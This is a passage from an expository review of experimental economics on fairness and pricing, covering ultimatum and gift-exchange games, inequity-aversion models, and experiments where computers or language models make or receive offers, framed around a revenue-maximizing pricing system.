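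A responder can only accept or reject an offer, but a worker can also accept a low wage and then do little work. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993) studied this in a laboratory labor market. Some participants played firms and offered wages, while others played workers, and there were more workers than jobs. Workers who accepted a wage then chose how much effort to supply. Effort earned money for the firm and cost the worker money, and firms could not enforce it by contract. A worker who cared only about money would always have chosen the minimum effort, and a firm that expected this would have paid as little as it could.

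In the experiment, workers tended to answer high wages with high effort and low wages with low effort, and firms kept paying higher wages than they needed to fill their jobs. Economists call this pattern gift exchange, because each side gives something the other cannot enforce. Herz and Taubinsky (2018) cite the experiment in *What Makes a Price Fair?* as evidence that gift exchange can cause involuntary unemployment. A firm that expects effort to fall with pay will not cut wages, even if unemployed people would take the job for less.

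In *Behavioral Constraints on Pricing*, Leibbrandt (2016) mentions an experiment by Cohn and colleagues (2014) in which people reduced their effort when they earned less than their peers. An optimizer would find this kind of retaliation harder to detect than a rejected offer, which appears in the data immediately. After a pay cut, the wage bill falls at once, but the loss of effort may take months to appear, and many firms never measure it.

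### Markets in which one refusal changes little

Herz and Taubinsky also ran two laboratory markets, in which people often accepted terms that many would reject in a one-to-one game. Students in Zurich divided 100 chips, each worth three times as much money to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money gave the responder 75 chips. In one market, one proposer faced two responders. If both accepted, chance decided which one got the deal, and the other got nothing. Proposers offered 31 chips on average, which would earn them nearly seven times as much as the responder. At least one responder accepted 92.5% of the time.

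In the other market, two proposers competed for a single responder. They offered 78 chips on average, and the responder accepted one of the two offers 99.2% of the time. The gap between offers in the two markets grew with practice, from about 23 chips in the first round to about 50 from the seventh round on. In both markets, the side without competitors did much better, regardless of what participants thought was fair.

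When two responders compete, refusing an offer is a poor way to punish the proposer, who loses the deal only if both reject. Individual responders in Zurich rejected about 23% of the offers, but both rejected only 7.5% of the time. A refusal therefore ended the deal in about one case out of three. Otherwise, the responder gave up money and the proposer collected anyway. With 20 responders, a refusal would hardly ever hurt the proposer. People who hate unfairness may then accept the same terms as people who don't care about it, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they find the terms fair.

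Competition also seems to override national differences. According to Oosterbeek and colleagues, Roth's team ran a market game as well as the ultimatum game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Players' behavior differed between cities in the ultimatum game but was alike in the market game.

The fan shop's customers are in a similar position during the heat wave. At $60 the fans sell out, and another 80 people would pay between $40 and $60. If one customer walks out in protest, the shop can probably sell that fan to someone else for a dollar or two less. The same customer has more power in a cool summer, when the shop has fans to spare and each lost customer is a lost sale. An evaluation that ends with the heat wave covers only the days when customers have the least power over the shop.

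People also can't punish unfair terms they can't see. Güth and Kocher describe a game in which the responder must answer yes or no without seeing the offer. Proposers in that game offer less than in the ultimatum game, though more than in the dictator game. With personalized pricing, shoppers always see their own price but usually can't see anyone else's.

### Different prices for the same goods

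Leibbrandt ran an experiment with 645 people, using real goods, including pralines and DVDs. Each participant received 28 Australian dollars and first bid for ten goods in auctions whose rules gave nobody a reason to bid more or less than a good was worth to them. Participants then became sellers or customers. In most groups, one seller faced two customers, saw what both had bid for each good, and quoted each a price. Depending on the group, the seller kept either 10% or all of the price.

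When customers saw only their own price, sellers charged the two customers different prices 77% of the time. When customers could also see each other's prices, and sellers knew this, that likelihood fell by about 41 percentage points. So fear of the customers' reaction was the main restraint, but not the only one. Even with private prices, sellers charged different prices only 44% of the time if the two customers' valuations were less than a dollar apart. They did so more often as the valuations moved further apart and they had more to gain.

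Customers were less likely to buy when the other customer paid less, even if their own price was no higher than their earlier bid. But they were more likely to buy when the other customer paid more, and some then bought goods for more than they had bid. Leibbrandt concludes that price discrimination does not generally antagonize customers. The explanation that fits best is that people use the other customer's price as a reference point. Let *v* be what the good is worth to a customer, *p* the customer's own price, *q* the other customer's price and *b* the weight on the comparison. The customer buys if

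*v* − *p* + *b*(*q* − *p*) > 0

If *b* = 1 and a fan costs $60, someone who values the fan at $70 refuses it when a neighbour pays $40, because 10 − 20 is negative. Someone who values it at $55 buys it when the neighbour pays $80, because −5 + 20 is positive.

If customers disliked unfairness as such, those who paid less should also have hesitated to make the second purchase. Most of the Dutch survey respondents, by contrast, disapproved of personal discounts even for themselves. The two results are compatible if people disapprove of a practice but still buy the bargain. An optimizer that learned only from sales would then learn that telling a customer about someone else's higher price increases sales.

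Public prices can also hurt the customers who value a good least. Suppose one customer would pay $20 and the other $1. A seller who charges each close to that amount risks losing the $20 sale when the first customer sees the second one's price. Charging both $20 loses only the $1 sale. Sellers in the experiment often did this, quoting the lower bidder more than that customer was willing to pay. A rule that made all prices public would probably reduce price discrimination, but some people would no longer be offered a price they could afford.

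Most of these patterns held when two sellers competed, and customers showed no preference for a seller who charged everyone the same. Giving buyers a say in the price may help more. In an experiment by Richards, an agribusiness professor at Arizona State University, letting consumers negotiate at least partly reversed the harm that their dislike of inequity did to sellers who charged people different prices.

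### How earlier deals change what people accept

After the markets in Zurich, the students in Herz and Taubinsky's experiment played 15 rounds of an ordinary ultimatum game with the same chips, one proposer to one responder. Before seeing each offer, responders stated the smallest number of chips they would accept. In the first round, the average minimum was 36 chips among those who had competed against another responder in the market, and 49, or 36% more, among those for whom two proposers had competed. Everyone was now playing the same game, and the students had been assigned to markets at random, so the difference must come from their earlier experience.

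The difference shrank over the rounds but did not disappear. It averaged about 10 chips across all 15 rounds, though this average is not very precise because there were only 75 responders. Herz and Taubinsky estimate that people from the harsh market felt entitled to about 40% of the money and people from the generous one to about 60%. Their data are equally consistent with both groups having the same idea of a fair share but differing in how much they minded getting less.

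Two further experiments separated the effect of people's own earnings from the effect of what they had observed. In one, players switched roles after the market, so former proposers judged offers. In the other, players learned the average offers in both markets. Observation accounted for 50% to 75% of the effect and personal earnings for the rest. Customers can therefore come to expect a high or low price by watching what other people pay.

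Kahneman and colleagues suspected in 1986 that people come to accept terms they first thought unfair, and this experiment supports them. It also complicates the advice to give an optimizer a longer evaluation window. Herz and Taubinsky point out that a high price today can make buyers more willing to pay a high price later, so a system with a long enough window might learn to raise prices early. Buyers would then accept its later prices as fair partly because its earlier prices had changed what they considered fair.

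### From the laboratory to the shop

Researchers usually offer small sums because their budgets are small. This matters less for prices, since many purchases are also small, and a shopper who refuses to buy a fan on principle gives up about as much as a laboratory responder does. Small sums are a poorer guide to rents, wages and medical bills, for which the experiments in the Indian villages are probably a better comparison.

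A more serious difference is that responders know how large the sum is, and customers usually don't. Larney and colleagues excluded studies in which responders did not know the sum, because earlier work had shown that such responders are offered less and accept less. This difference probably makes the standard game overstate how much resistance a shop would meet. Players also get the sum for free, which encourages them to think of an equal split, whereas a shopkeeper has bought the stock and can claim to have earned a margin.

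The procedure also affects the results. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that the rejection rate is about 13 percentage points higher when researchers ask responders to commit in advance to a lowest acceptable offer, as Herz and Taubinsky did, than when responders answer a specific offer. Güth and Kocher cite an experiment by Grimm and Mengel (2011) in which a compulsory delay before answering, which gave responders time to calm down, reduced the rejection of unfair offers. Similarly, a customer who is angry about a price in July has until the following spring to calm down.

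Many of these experiments are only partly anonymous. In the games that Henrich (2000) ran with the Machiguenga and in Los Angeles, players did not know who their partners were, but the experimenter did. Some players may also suspect that others will hear what they did, or that they will meet the same partner again. Henrich and colleagues doubted that either possibility explained their results, partly because many players told them otherwise afterwards. But people who know a researcher is recording their choices may still reject a bad offer to show that they have principles. Someone buying a fan alone on a phone has no such audience, but can post the price online for thousands of people to see, which no responder in these games could do.

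## Economic models of people who care about fairness

People who would reject $1.50 out of $10 from a single proposer accept almost anything when they have to compete for the deal. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, explain both results by adding just one assumption, that some people dislike unequal outcomes enough to give up money to avoid them. Economists call this inequity aversion. The people in the model are otherwise as calculating as those in any economics textbook. The model matters for an optimizer because every revenue forecast depends on an assumption about how counterparties react, even if it is only that they take whatever leaves them with more money.

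For two people, the value of an outcome to one of them is

*U* = *x* − *a* · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

where *x* is her own money and *y* is the other person's. The weight *a* measures how much she minds each dollar by which she is behind, and *b* how much she minds each dollar by which she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *a* is at least as large as *b*, because people in an earlier experiment disliked being behind more than being ahead. They also keep *b* between 0 and 1. Someone with *b* = 0.5 doesn't care whether she keeps a dollar or hands it over, since handing it over narrows the gap by two dollars. At *b* = 1 she would throw a dollar away just to be less far ahead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on *a*. A person with *a* = 4 will pay a dollar to take $1.25 from somebody richer.

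Now let a proposer offer a responder a share *s* of a sum of 1, with *s* below one half. If she accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − *s* and is ahead of her by 1 − 2*s*, so the deal is worth *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) to her. Rejecting is worth 0. She therefore accepts if

*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which rearranges to *s* ≥ *a*/(1 + 2*a*)

The threshold rises with *a* and approaches but never reaches one half. She always accepts half or more, because with *b* below 1 she would never destroy the whole sum just to avoid being ahead.

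Fehr and Schmidt estimate that *a* is 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for the remaining 10%. These groups require at least 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 4/9 of the sum, respectively. If responders accept when they are indifferent, a proposer who cares only about money can expect the following:

| Share offered | Who accepts | Responders accepting | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
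| 0 | *a* = 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 1/4 | *a* = 0 or 0.5 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | *a* = 0, 0.5 or 1 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 4/9 | Everyone | 100% | 0.56 |
| 1/2 | Everyone | 100% | 0.50 |

A system that assumed people want only money would offer nothing and expect to keep the whole sum. It would earn 0.30 on average, half of what it could get by offering a third. The loss comes from its prediction, not its objective. Small errors are costly too. If the system offered 0.30 instead of a third, everyone with *a* = 1 would refuse and its average earnings would drop to 0.42. One person in ten would refuse even the best offer, but winning them over would mean giving up another ninth of the sum in every deal.

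These percentages are rough. Fehr and Schmidt chose them to match how often people reject offers in ultimatum games, so their fit with those games is weak evidence for them. The best offer of a third is also below the 40% or half that Güth and Kocher drew from the experiments. A better test is whether the percentages also fit games that Fehr and Schmidt did not use to choose them.

### Why competition makes the same people look selfish

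In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière (1997), five responders competed for a share of one proposer's money. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15%. The model can explain this without changing anybody's preferences, because a refusal achieves nothing if another responder will take any offer. With five responders drawn from the estimated population, the chance that at least one has *a* = 0, and would therefore accept any offer, is 83%.

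Even a group whose members all care about fairness becomes easier to exploit as it grows. Suppose a responder doesn't mind being ahead (*b* = 0) and all her rivals refuse. With *N* responders in total, the smallest share she will accept is *a*/(*N* + 2*a*). For *a* = 1, that is 1/3 with one responder, 1/7 with five and 1/22 with twenty. The share falls because the model averages her dislike of inequality over everyone else in the group, and the proposer is only one of them. If she compared herself with the proposer alone, she would demand a larger share.

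Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition cancels the effect of fairness unless one of the competitors can punish the other side by destroying some of the gains. They therefore expect fairness to matter less in most markets for goods than in labor markets, where an underpaid worker can do less work. The power to punish also matters in games where players contribute to a common fund. Each dollar contributed benefits the group but returns less than a dollar to the giver. In the experiments without punishment that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round. When Fehr and Gächter (1996) let players pay to fine one another, about 80% contributed everything they had. In the model, one person who hates having less than others can be enough to make a group of four contribute.

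Fehr and Schmidt wrote in 1999 that workers can hurt an employer by reducing their effort, but consumers have no comparable option. Buyers who can post reviews now have a weak version of it, since they can buy a product and still reduce the shop's sales with a bad review.

The model wrongly predicts that people in the dictator game will give either half or nothing. In one experiment, 60% gave something in between. The model assumes that people's dislike of being ahead grows in a straight line with the size of the gap. Replacing the line with a curve fixes the prediction but makes the model harder to use.

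### Outcomes or intentions

In the formula above, a responder considers only how much each person ends up with. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, assumes instead that people respond to what they think the other person intended. They will give up money to help someone who is being kind to them and to hurt someone who is being unkind.

Rabin measures kindness by comparing what a person gives with what he could have given. The benchmark is halfway between the most and the least that the other person could get from a division that wastes nothing. Giving less than the benchmark counts as unkind. If *k* is how kind the other person seems to be and *h* is how kind she is in return, her total satisfaction is

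*U* = *x* + *k*(1 + *h*)

When *k* is negative, she gains by making *h* negative too. When the other person had no choice, *k* is zero and she simply takes the money. In Rabin's example, someone who is forced to contribute to a public good earns no gratitude for it.

The two models therefore make different predictions about an unequal split that nobody chose. Suppose a rule gives the proposer $8 and the responder $2, and the proposer has no alternative. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder with *a* = 0.5 rejects the $2 because it is less than a quarter of the sum. In Rabin's model, she accepts because she has nobody to punish. Experiments partly support each model. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found far fewer rejections when the proposer's only alternative was worse for the responder, as Rabin's model predicts. But in Blount's (1995) experiment, some responders rejected low offers made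 by a random device, although they demanded more when a person had chosen the offer.

Fehr and Schmidt reply that *a* can also stand for anger at bad intentions, as long as the situation stays the same. This keeps the formula usable for bargaining between people, but a value of *a* measured there may be wrong when software makes the offer. Experiments with computer proposers address this question.

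The models' predictions also differ for large sums. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand multiplies every term in Fehr and Schmidt's formula by a thousand, so the responder's threshold stays at the same percentage. In Rabin's formula, the kindness terms have a fixed limit, so money outweighs them once the sums are large enough. In the experiments in Indian villages, rejections fell as the sum grew, which supports Rabin's model on this point.

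Rabin applies the model to a monopolist whose product costs *c* to make and is worth *v* to a consumer. The highest price at which she will still buy is

*p* = *c* + 2(*v* − *c*)² / (1 + 2(*v* − *c*))

which is always less than *v*. If *v* − *c* is 1, the seller can take two-thirds of the gain from the sale, and if it is 10, about 95%. Rabin did not fix the units, so only the direction means anything. A monopolist who wants as much profit as possible has to leave the consumer something, but less and less of the gain as the stakes rise. The acceptable price also goes up with the seller's cost if the consumer knows that cost, which fits the Canadians' tolerance of dearer lettuce.

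Consumers in this model who buy at an unkind price resent the treatment, so they end up worse off than they would be if they cared only about money. Rabin argues that economists should count this loss, which a revenue objective can't measure, even when the stakes are so high that the resentment changes nobody's behavior.

### Anger at a firm's motives

Splitting a sum equally makes sense to two strangers in a laboratory, but few shoppers expect to share a shop's gains equally. Rotemberg (2004), in *Fair Pricing*, points out that the division of gains between firms and customers depends heavily on market power, and that people can think a firm unfair even while it is losing money. He proposes that customers care about a firm's motives. They start by assuming that it puts at least some weight on their welfare, and they hold on to that belief until its behavior makes the belief untenable, much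 as a statistician holds on to a hypothesis until the data reject it. In his formula, a customer's well-being is

*W* = *x* + (*λ* − *ξ*) · *y*

where *x* is what she gets from the deal, *y* is what the firm gets and *λ* is her ordinary goodwill toward it. The anger term *ξ* is zero as long as she can still believe that the firm is benevolent. Once she can't, it jumps to a value larger than *λ*. The weight on the firm's gain then turns negative, and she will give something up to hurt it.

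In Rotemberg's *Customer anger at price increases, changes in the frequency of price adjustment* (2005), as Eyster and colleagues summarize it, customers buy a normal amount until they lose faith in the firm and then buy nothing. Firms that care only about profit fear that sudden loss, so they behave as benevolent firms would and don't pass on small cost increases. An optimizer that learned from its own sales could easily miss the danger, because every price it had tried without losing customers' faith would show normal demand, with no sign of how close the limit was.

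Rotemberg adds that people feel regret when they pay more for something than they could have paid earlier, and that a benevolent firm would want to spare them this. That would explain why many firms announce price increases in advance, even though customers can then stock up at the old price. His account also addresses a case that is hard for dual entitlement to explain. When a shop holds its price in an emergency and sells out, the people who go home with nothing haven't received the usual terms, yet most people still call the unchanged price fair. Rotemberg argues that holding the price spares customers regret over paying more but leaves some regretting that they missed out, and that a benevolent owner would accept this if there were few enough of them. He cites a Washington Post story from September 2003 about a Home Depot manager who found 1,000 flashlights during a hurricane warning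 and began selling them at $4.97. A supervisor made him charge the list price of $11.98. Some customers complained, and he later got permission to go back to $4.97.

The published version, Rotemberg's *Fair Pricing* (2011), predicts that a firm that wants to look benevolent may charge less to low-income groups, for whom a dollar matters more, but will avoid charging people more merely because they are less likely to walk away. Personalized pricing usually aims to charge those people more. The Dutch survey only partly supports the prediction. Respondents liked student discounts, but on balance they disapproved of a market vendor who offered lower prices to people who looked poor.

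### Hidden costs and the perceived markup

In the models described so far, a customer refuses an unfair deal at least partly to make the other side worse off. Eyster and colleagues make a simpler assumption, that people enjoy a thing less when they think it is overpriced, so they buy less of it whether or not this hurts the seller. The difference matters when a seller has many customers, because one shopper among thousands can't punish a supermarket by refusing to buy its coffee, but she may still want the coffee less if she thinks it is overpriced.

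A markup here is the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. Since customers rarely know the cost, what counts is the markup they perceive. Each unit they buy is worth its normal value multiplied by a fairness factor, which falls as the perceived markup rises. The monopolist that earns the most profit then sets its true markup at

*M* = 1 + 1/(*ε* − 1) · 1/(1 + *γφ*)

where *ε* is the percentage by which sales would fall after a 1% price rise if nobody cared about fairness, and *φ* is the percentage by which the fairness factor falls when the perceived markup rises by 1%. The number *γ* measures how badly customers read costs from prices. At *γ* = 1 they stick to their old belief about the cost whatever the price, and at *γ* = 0 they work it out exactly. If *φ* or *γ* is zero, *M* is the textbook markup, *ε*/(*ε* − 1). Otherwise it is lower, because a higher price now puts customers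 off twice, by costing them more and by looking greedier.

Suppose that *ε* = 5 and a fan costs the shop $32. If nobody cares about fairness, *M* is 1.25 and the fan sells for $40. Suppose instead that customers do care, with *γ* = 0.8 and the paper's simplest fairness factor, which equals 1 at a perceived markup of 1.25 and falls by 0.01 for every 0.01 above that. Once customers are used to the price, *φ* is 1.25, *γφ* is 1 and *M* is 1.125, so the price is $36. The table compares this result with those under other assumptions about what customers know, and then shows the effect of a 10% increase in cost.

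| Customers | Price when the fan costs $32 | Price when it costs $35.20 | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not care about fairness | $40 | $44 | 10% |
| Care, and can see the cost | $36 | $39.60 | 10% |
| Care, and infer the cost exactly from the price | $40 | $44 | 10% |
| Care, and infer too little from the price | $36 | $39.24 | 9% |

Caring about fairness does not protect customers who infer costs perfectly. In equilibrium, they expect every firm to charge the textbook markup, so when they see a price twice as high, they conclude that the cost is also twice as high. No price in the normal range then seems greedy to them, so a firm can charge as much as it would if they didn't care about fairness.

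In the last row, the price rises by a smaller percentage than the cost because customers underestimate how much the shop's cost has risen. At $36, they believe the fan costs the shop $28.80. When the price goes to $39.24, they raise that guess by only about 50 cents, although the true cost has gone up by $3.20, and they attribute the rest to a bigger markup. They feel worse treated even though the shop has cut its true markup from 12.5% of cost to about 11.5%. The shop does this because people who already suspect a high markup react more strongly to a further price increase.

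Real prices respond to costs even less than prices do in this example. Eyster and colleagues average four studies of manufacturers, in Sweden, India, Mexico and the United States, and find that a 10% rise in costs raises prices by about 4%. Other theories can produce the same pattern, so this average is weak support for theirs. Laboratory markets allow a closer test, and in several experiments prices moved more after costs changed when buyers could see the costs than when they couldn't, as the model predicts.

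### Restraint only over what customers can see

In each of these models, a selfish party can therefore hold back even with *w* = 0 in the earlier formula. Eyster and colleagues found this kind of restraint among 31 French bakers they interviewed in 2007. The bakers raised the price of bread when flour, utilities or wages cost more, but refused to raise it at weekends, in the tourist season or while a local competitor was on holiday. They said customers would think such increases unfair and go elsewhere.

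But the restraint depends on what customers believe, and they can be wrong in the firm's favor. If the cost of the fan falls by 10%, to $28.80, the shop in the last row of the table cuts its price to about $32.70. Its true markup rises from 12.5% to 13.5% of cost, while customers think it has dropped from 25% to about 16%. A shop could gain more by persuading customers that its costs are high, which lowers the markup they perceive at any price. In Rotemberg's model, too, a firm only has to keep customers from seeing enough to reject the idea that it is benevolent. Consistent with this, Leibbrandt's sellers charged different prices far more often when customers could not compare them.

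Fehr and Schmidt's estimates suggest how much a proposer could gain by hiding the size of the sum. Suppose the sum is $10 but the proposer makes responders believe it is $6. An offer of $2.67 then looks like 4/9 of the money, and everyone accepts it. The proposer keeps $7.33. When responders know the true sum, the proposer's best offer earns an average of $6, and one responder in ten refuses it. The deception gives responders a smaller share, but none of them refuse, so anyone who used refusals to measure unfairness would conclude that the deception had made the outcome fairer.

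## Experiments in which the other party is a machine

If the fan shop's customers learn that software chose the $60 price, they might forgive the price because software has no ill will, or they might blame the shop, whose staff told the software to maximize revenue. Models in which people react to intentions point toward forgiveness, while models in which people care only about outcomes predict the same reaction as if a person had chosen the price. Experimenters have studied this question by replacing the human proposer in an ultimatum game with a coin, a computer or, more recently, a language model.

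### Offers made by chance or by a computer

People will usually settle for less when a random device makes the offer, as Blount found in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995). *Fairness overrides reputation* describes a similar test with 45 psychology students, who learned that a coin flip would decide whether the proposer offered them an 8–2 or a 5–5 split. They rejected 8–2 less often than 50 people in a companion experiment, where the proposer had chosen the split. The proposer kept the 8 either way, so the difference is probably because the proposer in the coin-flip test didn't intend the unequal split. But this is a single comparison between two small groups, and the difference is only just statistically significant.

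Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, compared responses to offers from people and from a computer. The computer had no intentions, and no person would gain from its offers. The researchers scanned the brains of 19 people while showing each of them 20 offers to split $10. Ten offers supposedly came from people the participant had just met and ten from a computer, but they had fixed all the offers beforehand so that the two sets would be identical. Participants accepted every equal split. The table shows how often they rejected the lowest offers.

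| Offer out of $10 | Rejected when it came from a person | Rejected when it came from a computer |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 47% | 16% |
| $1 | 61% | 34% |

The percentages for the computer follow from the paper's test statistics, which fit 6 and 13 rejections out of 38 offers. The anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, was also more active when unfair offers came from people than when the same offers came from the computer. Sanfey and colleagues conclude that participants reacted more strongly, emotionally, when a person treated them unfairly.

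The result fits the idea that people forgive a machine because it has no intent to harm them. But the computer also had no use for the money, so participants may have been less bothered because nobody was gaining at their expense. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* points out that they still rejected many of the computer's offers, even though no person would have received the larger share. Models based on a dislike of being behind or a wish to punish unkindness don't explain these rejections, because there was no person to fall behind or to punish. Perhaps some participants treated the computer as a person out of habit, or felt that the researchers were insulting them by offering a dollar.

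Later experiments had mixed results. In *Money talks*, responders rejected 34% of proposals from humans and 18% of those from computers, counting fair and unfair proposals together. But in *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, where each offer also gave a share to a passive third player, responders accepted 53% of the computer's offers and 52% of the humans'. Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) found the opposite of Sanfey's result in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*. Over 21 rounds, people were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI than from a human. Playing many rounds gives a responder a practical reason to refuse, since the proposer may offer more next time, and people may have expected refusing to work better on an AI.

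### Who gets the machine's share

The disagreement may arise partly because researchers tell participants different things about where the machine's money goes. *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan* describes an ultimatum game in which participants learned that the computer's winnings would go back into the laboratory's funds. In *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2022) reviewed the instructions of earlier experiments in a field of more than 160 studies. They found that the experiments differed drastically in who received the machine's earnings and in what participants knew about this.

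Von Schenk and colleagues then tested how much this matters in an online experiment in which 1,198 people decided whether to share money with a counterpart. The table gives the results from the published version of their paper.

| Counterpart, and who gets its money | Participants who shared |
|---|---|
| A human, who keeps it | 29.9% |
| A machine; a person who makes no decisions gets it | 24.3% |
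| A machine; its programmer gets it | 23.5% |
| A machine; participants are not told who gets it | 14.5% |
| A machine, which "earns" it itself | 13.4% |
| A machine; nobody gets it | 9.4% |

Participants were more than twice as likely to share when the machine's money went to a person as when it went to nobody. When they weren't told who would get the money, they behaved much as if nobody would. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, attributes this to people forming self-serving beliefs about the payoffs. Shoppers would find it harder to believe that nobody profits from an expensive fan.

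The programmer is the party in this experiment most like a company, since programmers decide how a machine behaves and this one also collects what it earns. But the experiment measured generosity, which can make people less willing to punish. Someone who feels kindly toward the person behind a machine might accept a poor offer for that person's sake. A large retailer probably can't rely on the same kindness.

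### Language models that decide for someone else

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment with a language model. The researchers recruited 3,552 people online, of whom 2,905 played five two-player games. An early version of ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of participants, and a real person always kept what it won. Where its use was visible, the other player made one decision in case a human had decided and another in case ChatGPT had, so the researchers could compare how the same person treated both.

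In the ultimatum game, the players divided 10 units. The lowest offer that responders would accept averaged 4.12 units from a human and 4.17 from ChatGPT, a statistically significant but small difference. Sanfey's participants were far more lenient toward a computer than toward a human, but these participants were not. The most likely reason is that a human received ChatGPT's share in this experiment, although the two experiments were also run two decades apart and participants were asked for their decisions in different ways.

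As proposers, participants offered 4.81 units when a human would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. They may have guessed, correctly, that ChatGPT would accept less. But they also treated it worse in other games. In a game where one player can entrust money to the other, 74% trusted a human and 62% trusted ChatGPT. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by betraying the other but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do, 56% cooperated with a human and 49% with ChatGPT. Participants also reported caring less about equality when an AI made the other person's decision.

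These effects depended on participants knowing whether a human or ChatGPT had decided, so disclosing the software has a drawback. When participants could not tell, they behaved as they did toward humans, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. They handed slightly more of their own decisions to ChatGPT when nobody would find out (41%) than when the other side would find out (38%). A separate group of 647 people tried to identify ChatGPT's decisions, and in most of the games they did no better than guessing unless they could also read its written reasons.

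These decisions don't show whether people think software should follow different rules. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked about the rules directly in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, which reports two experiments with 2,658 people. They paid participants extra for correctly guessing which answer most others would give, so that people would report a shared norm and not just a private opinion. Ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

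In one experiment, 1,153 British participants rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Some read about a person who divided the money, and others about a person who left the decision to a language model. An equal split got the highest rating in both versions, but participants rated eight of the eleven possible splits lower when the model made them. Ratings were 0.21 lower when the recipient got £4 and 0.20 lower when the recipient got £5, so much of the objection seems to be to leaving the decision to a model at all, rather than to an ungenerous split. The gap was smaller for splits that favored the recipient, so the objection also depended on how the model divided the money.

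In the other experiment, 1,505 Americans judged whether it was appropriate to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They thought it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than the same offer from a person. Their judgments differed only for offers above half. Rejecting 8 out of 10 scored 0.15 higher when a model had made the offer, although the responder would lose the 8. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a model to be unfair to the person it represents. If so, people expect a model to look after its owner while still dealing fairly with others. Participants also found it just as acceptable for a model to reject an offer on somebody's behalf as for that person to do so. A shopper's AI agent that refuses a $60 fan would therefore probably offend nobody.

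### Bargaining with players labelled AI

People may also treat an AI badly before it has made any offer. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) analyzed how 2,234 Americans bargained in groups of three. Each group had 12 points to divide. Any two players could agree to split the points and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree on a split. Each group stayed together for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined the players' bonus.

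The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, and players could not see their own label. Differences in bargaining therefore cannot be due to some players being machines. The design also means that the results concern people's beliefs about AI, not the offers of any real system.

Players who faced one human and one AI opponent made higher opening offers to the human. Those labelled human offered 3.33 points on average to the human and 2.39 to the AI, and those labelled AI offered 3.23 and 2.58. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about £0.73 a round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled human. Players labelled AI were left out of agreements more often, which accounted for 29% of the gap. The rest came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. The gap did not clearly narrow over the ten rounds.

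Some groups read that the AI acted independently and others that it acted for a human. If people mainly wanted to be fair to whoever was behind the AI, the gap should have been smaller in the groups with a human behind it. The gap was £0.148 a round in those groups and £0.160 in the others. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, though the data don't rule out a modest effect. In von Schenk's experiment, by contrast, people were far more generous when a human benefited. People may have less opportunity to be generous when they bargain for points than when they decide whether to make a gift.

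A firm that sends an AI agent to negotiate with suppliers could get worse opening offers than if it sent a human, even if the agent has never treated anyone unfairly. A forecast based on how people bargain with each other would not account for this.

### Forgiving the software or blaming the firm

*AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 people. When asked directly, participants blamed an AI less than a human for an unfair allocation. After an AI treated them unfairly, they were also less willing to pay to punish an unfair human in an unrelated decision. Zhang (2024), in a poster on the work, attributes this to people having less desire to punish injustice when they have assigned less blame. *When AI is Fairer Than Humans* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,880 Americans, in which self-interest biased people's judgments of fairness less when an AI had made the decision.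 The paper links this partly to people seeing less of a mind in the AI.

But people who blame the software less may still blame its owner more. An experiment can separate the two only if it varies what the owner did while the same person keeps the money. The coin-flip experiment partly does this, because the human proposer gained either way and people still became more lenient. But a coin has no objective, and the proposer had not chosen it to make money.

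Dvorak and colleagues came closer to testing whether people blame whoever puts a machine in charge. In some groups, chance decided whether ChatGPT would take over a participant's decision, and in others the participant chose to delegate it. If people do assign blame this way, they should be less kind to participants who chose to delegate. On an index of prosocial behavior, they scored 0.53 toward those participants and 0.55 where chance had decided, a difference that could easily be accidental. Some participants could also shape ChatGPT's decisions by stating, for example, whether they preferred selfishness or altruism. The people dealing with them knew this, but it made no detectable difference to how they behaved.

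These results are weak evidence against the idea that people blame the owner. Handing a decision to ChatGPT is milder than ordering it to take as much as possible. Participants also stated their preferences before they knew which games they would play, so nobody could accuse them of designing a greedy bargainer.

In most of these games, no company profits from the machine's offer. The money goes to another participant, to the laboratory or to nobody. But the fan shop's owner bought the software, chose revenue as its objective and keeps the extra $20 per fan. Who profits could matter a great deal, since most of the objection to the doll auction in Kahneman and colleagues' survey disappeared when the proceeds went to charity. Public anger over pricing software is also usually directed at a company.

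A better test for prices would offer shoppers the same $60 fan and tell some of them that a manager had set the price and others that software had. It would also vary whether the shop or a charity kept the extra money, and whether the shop had set the software to maximize revenue or just to follow the market. If shoppers forgive machines, fewer should refuse the software's price than the manager's, even when the shop profits. If they blame the firm, that difference should disappear when they know the shop profits from an objective it chose.

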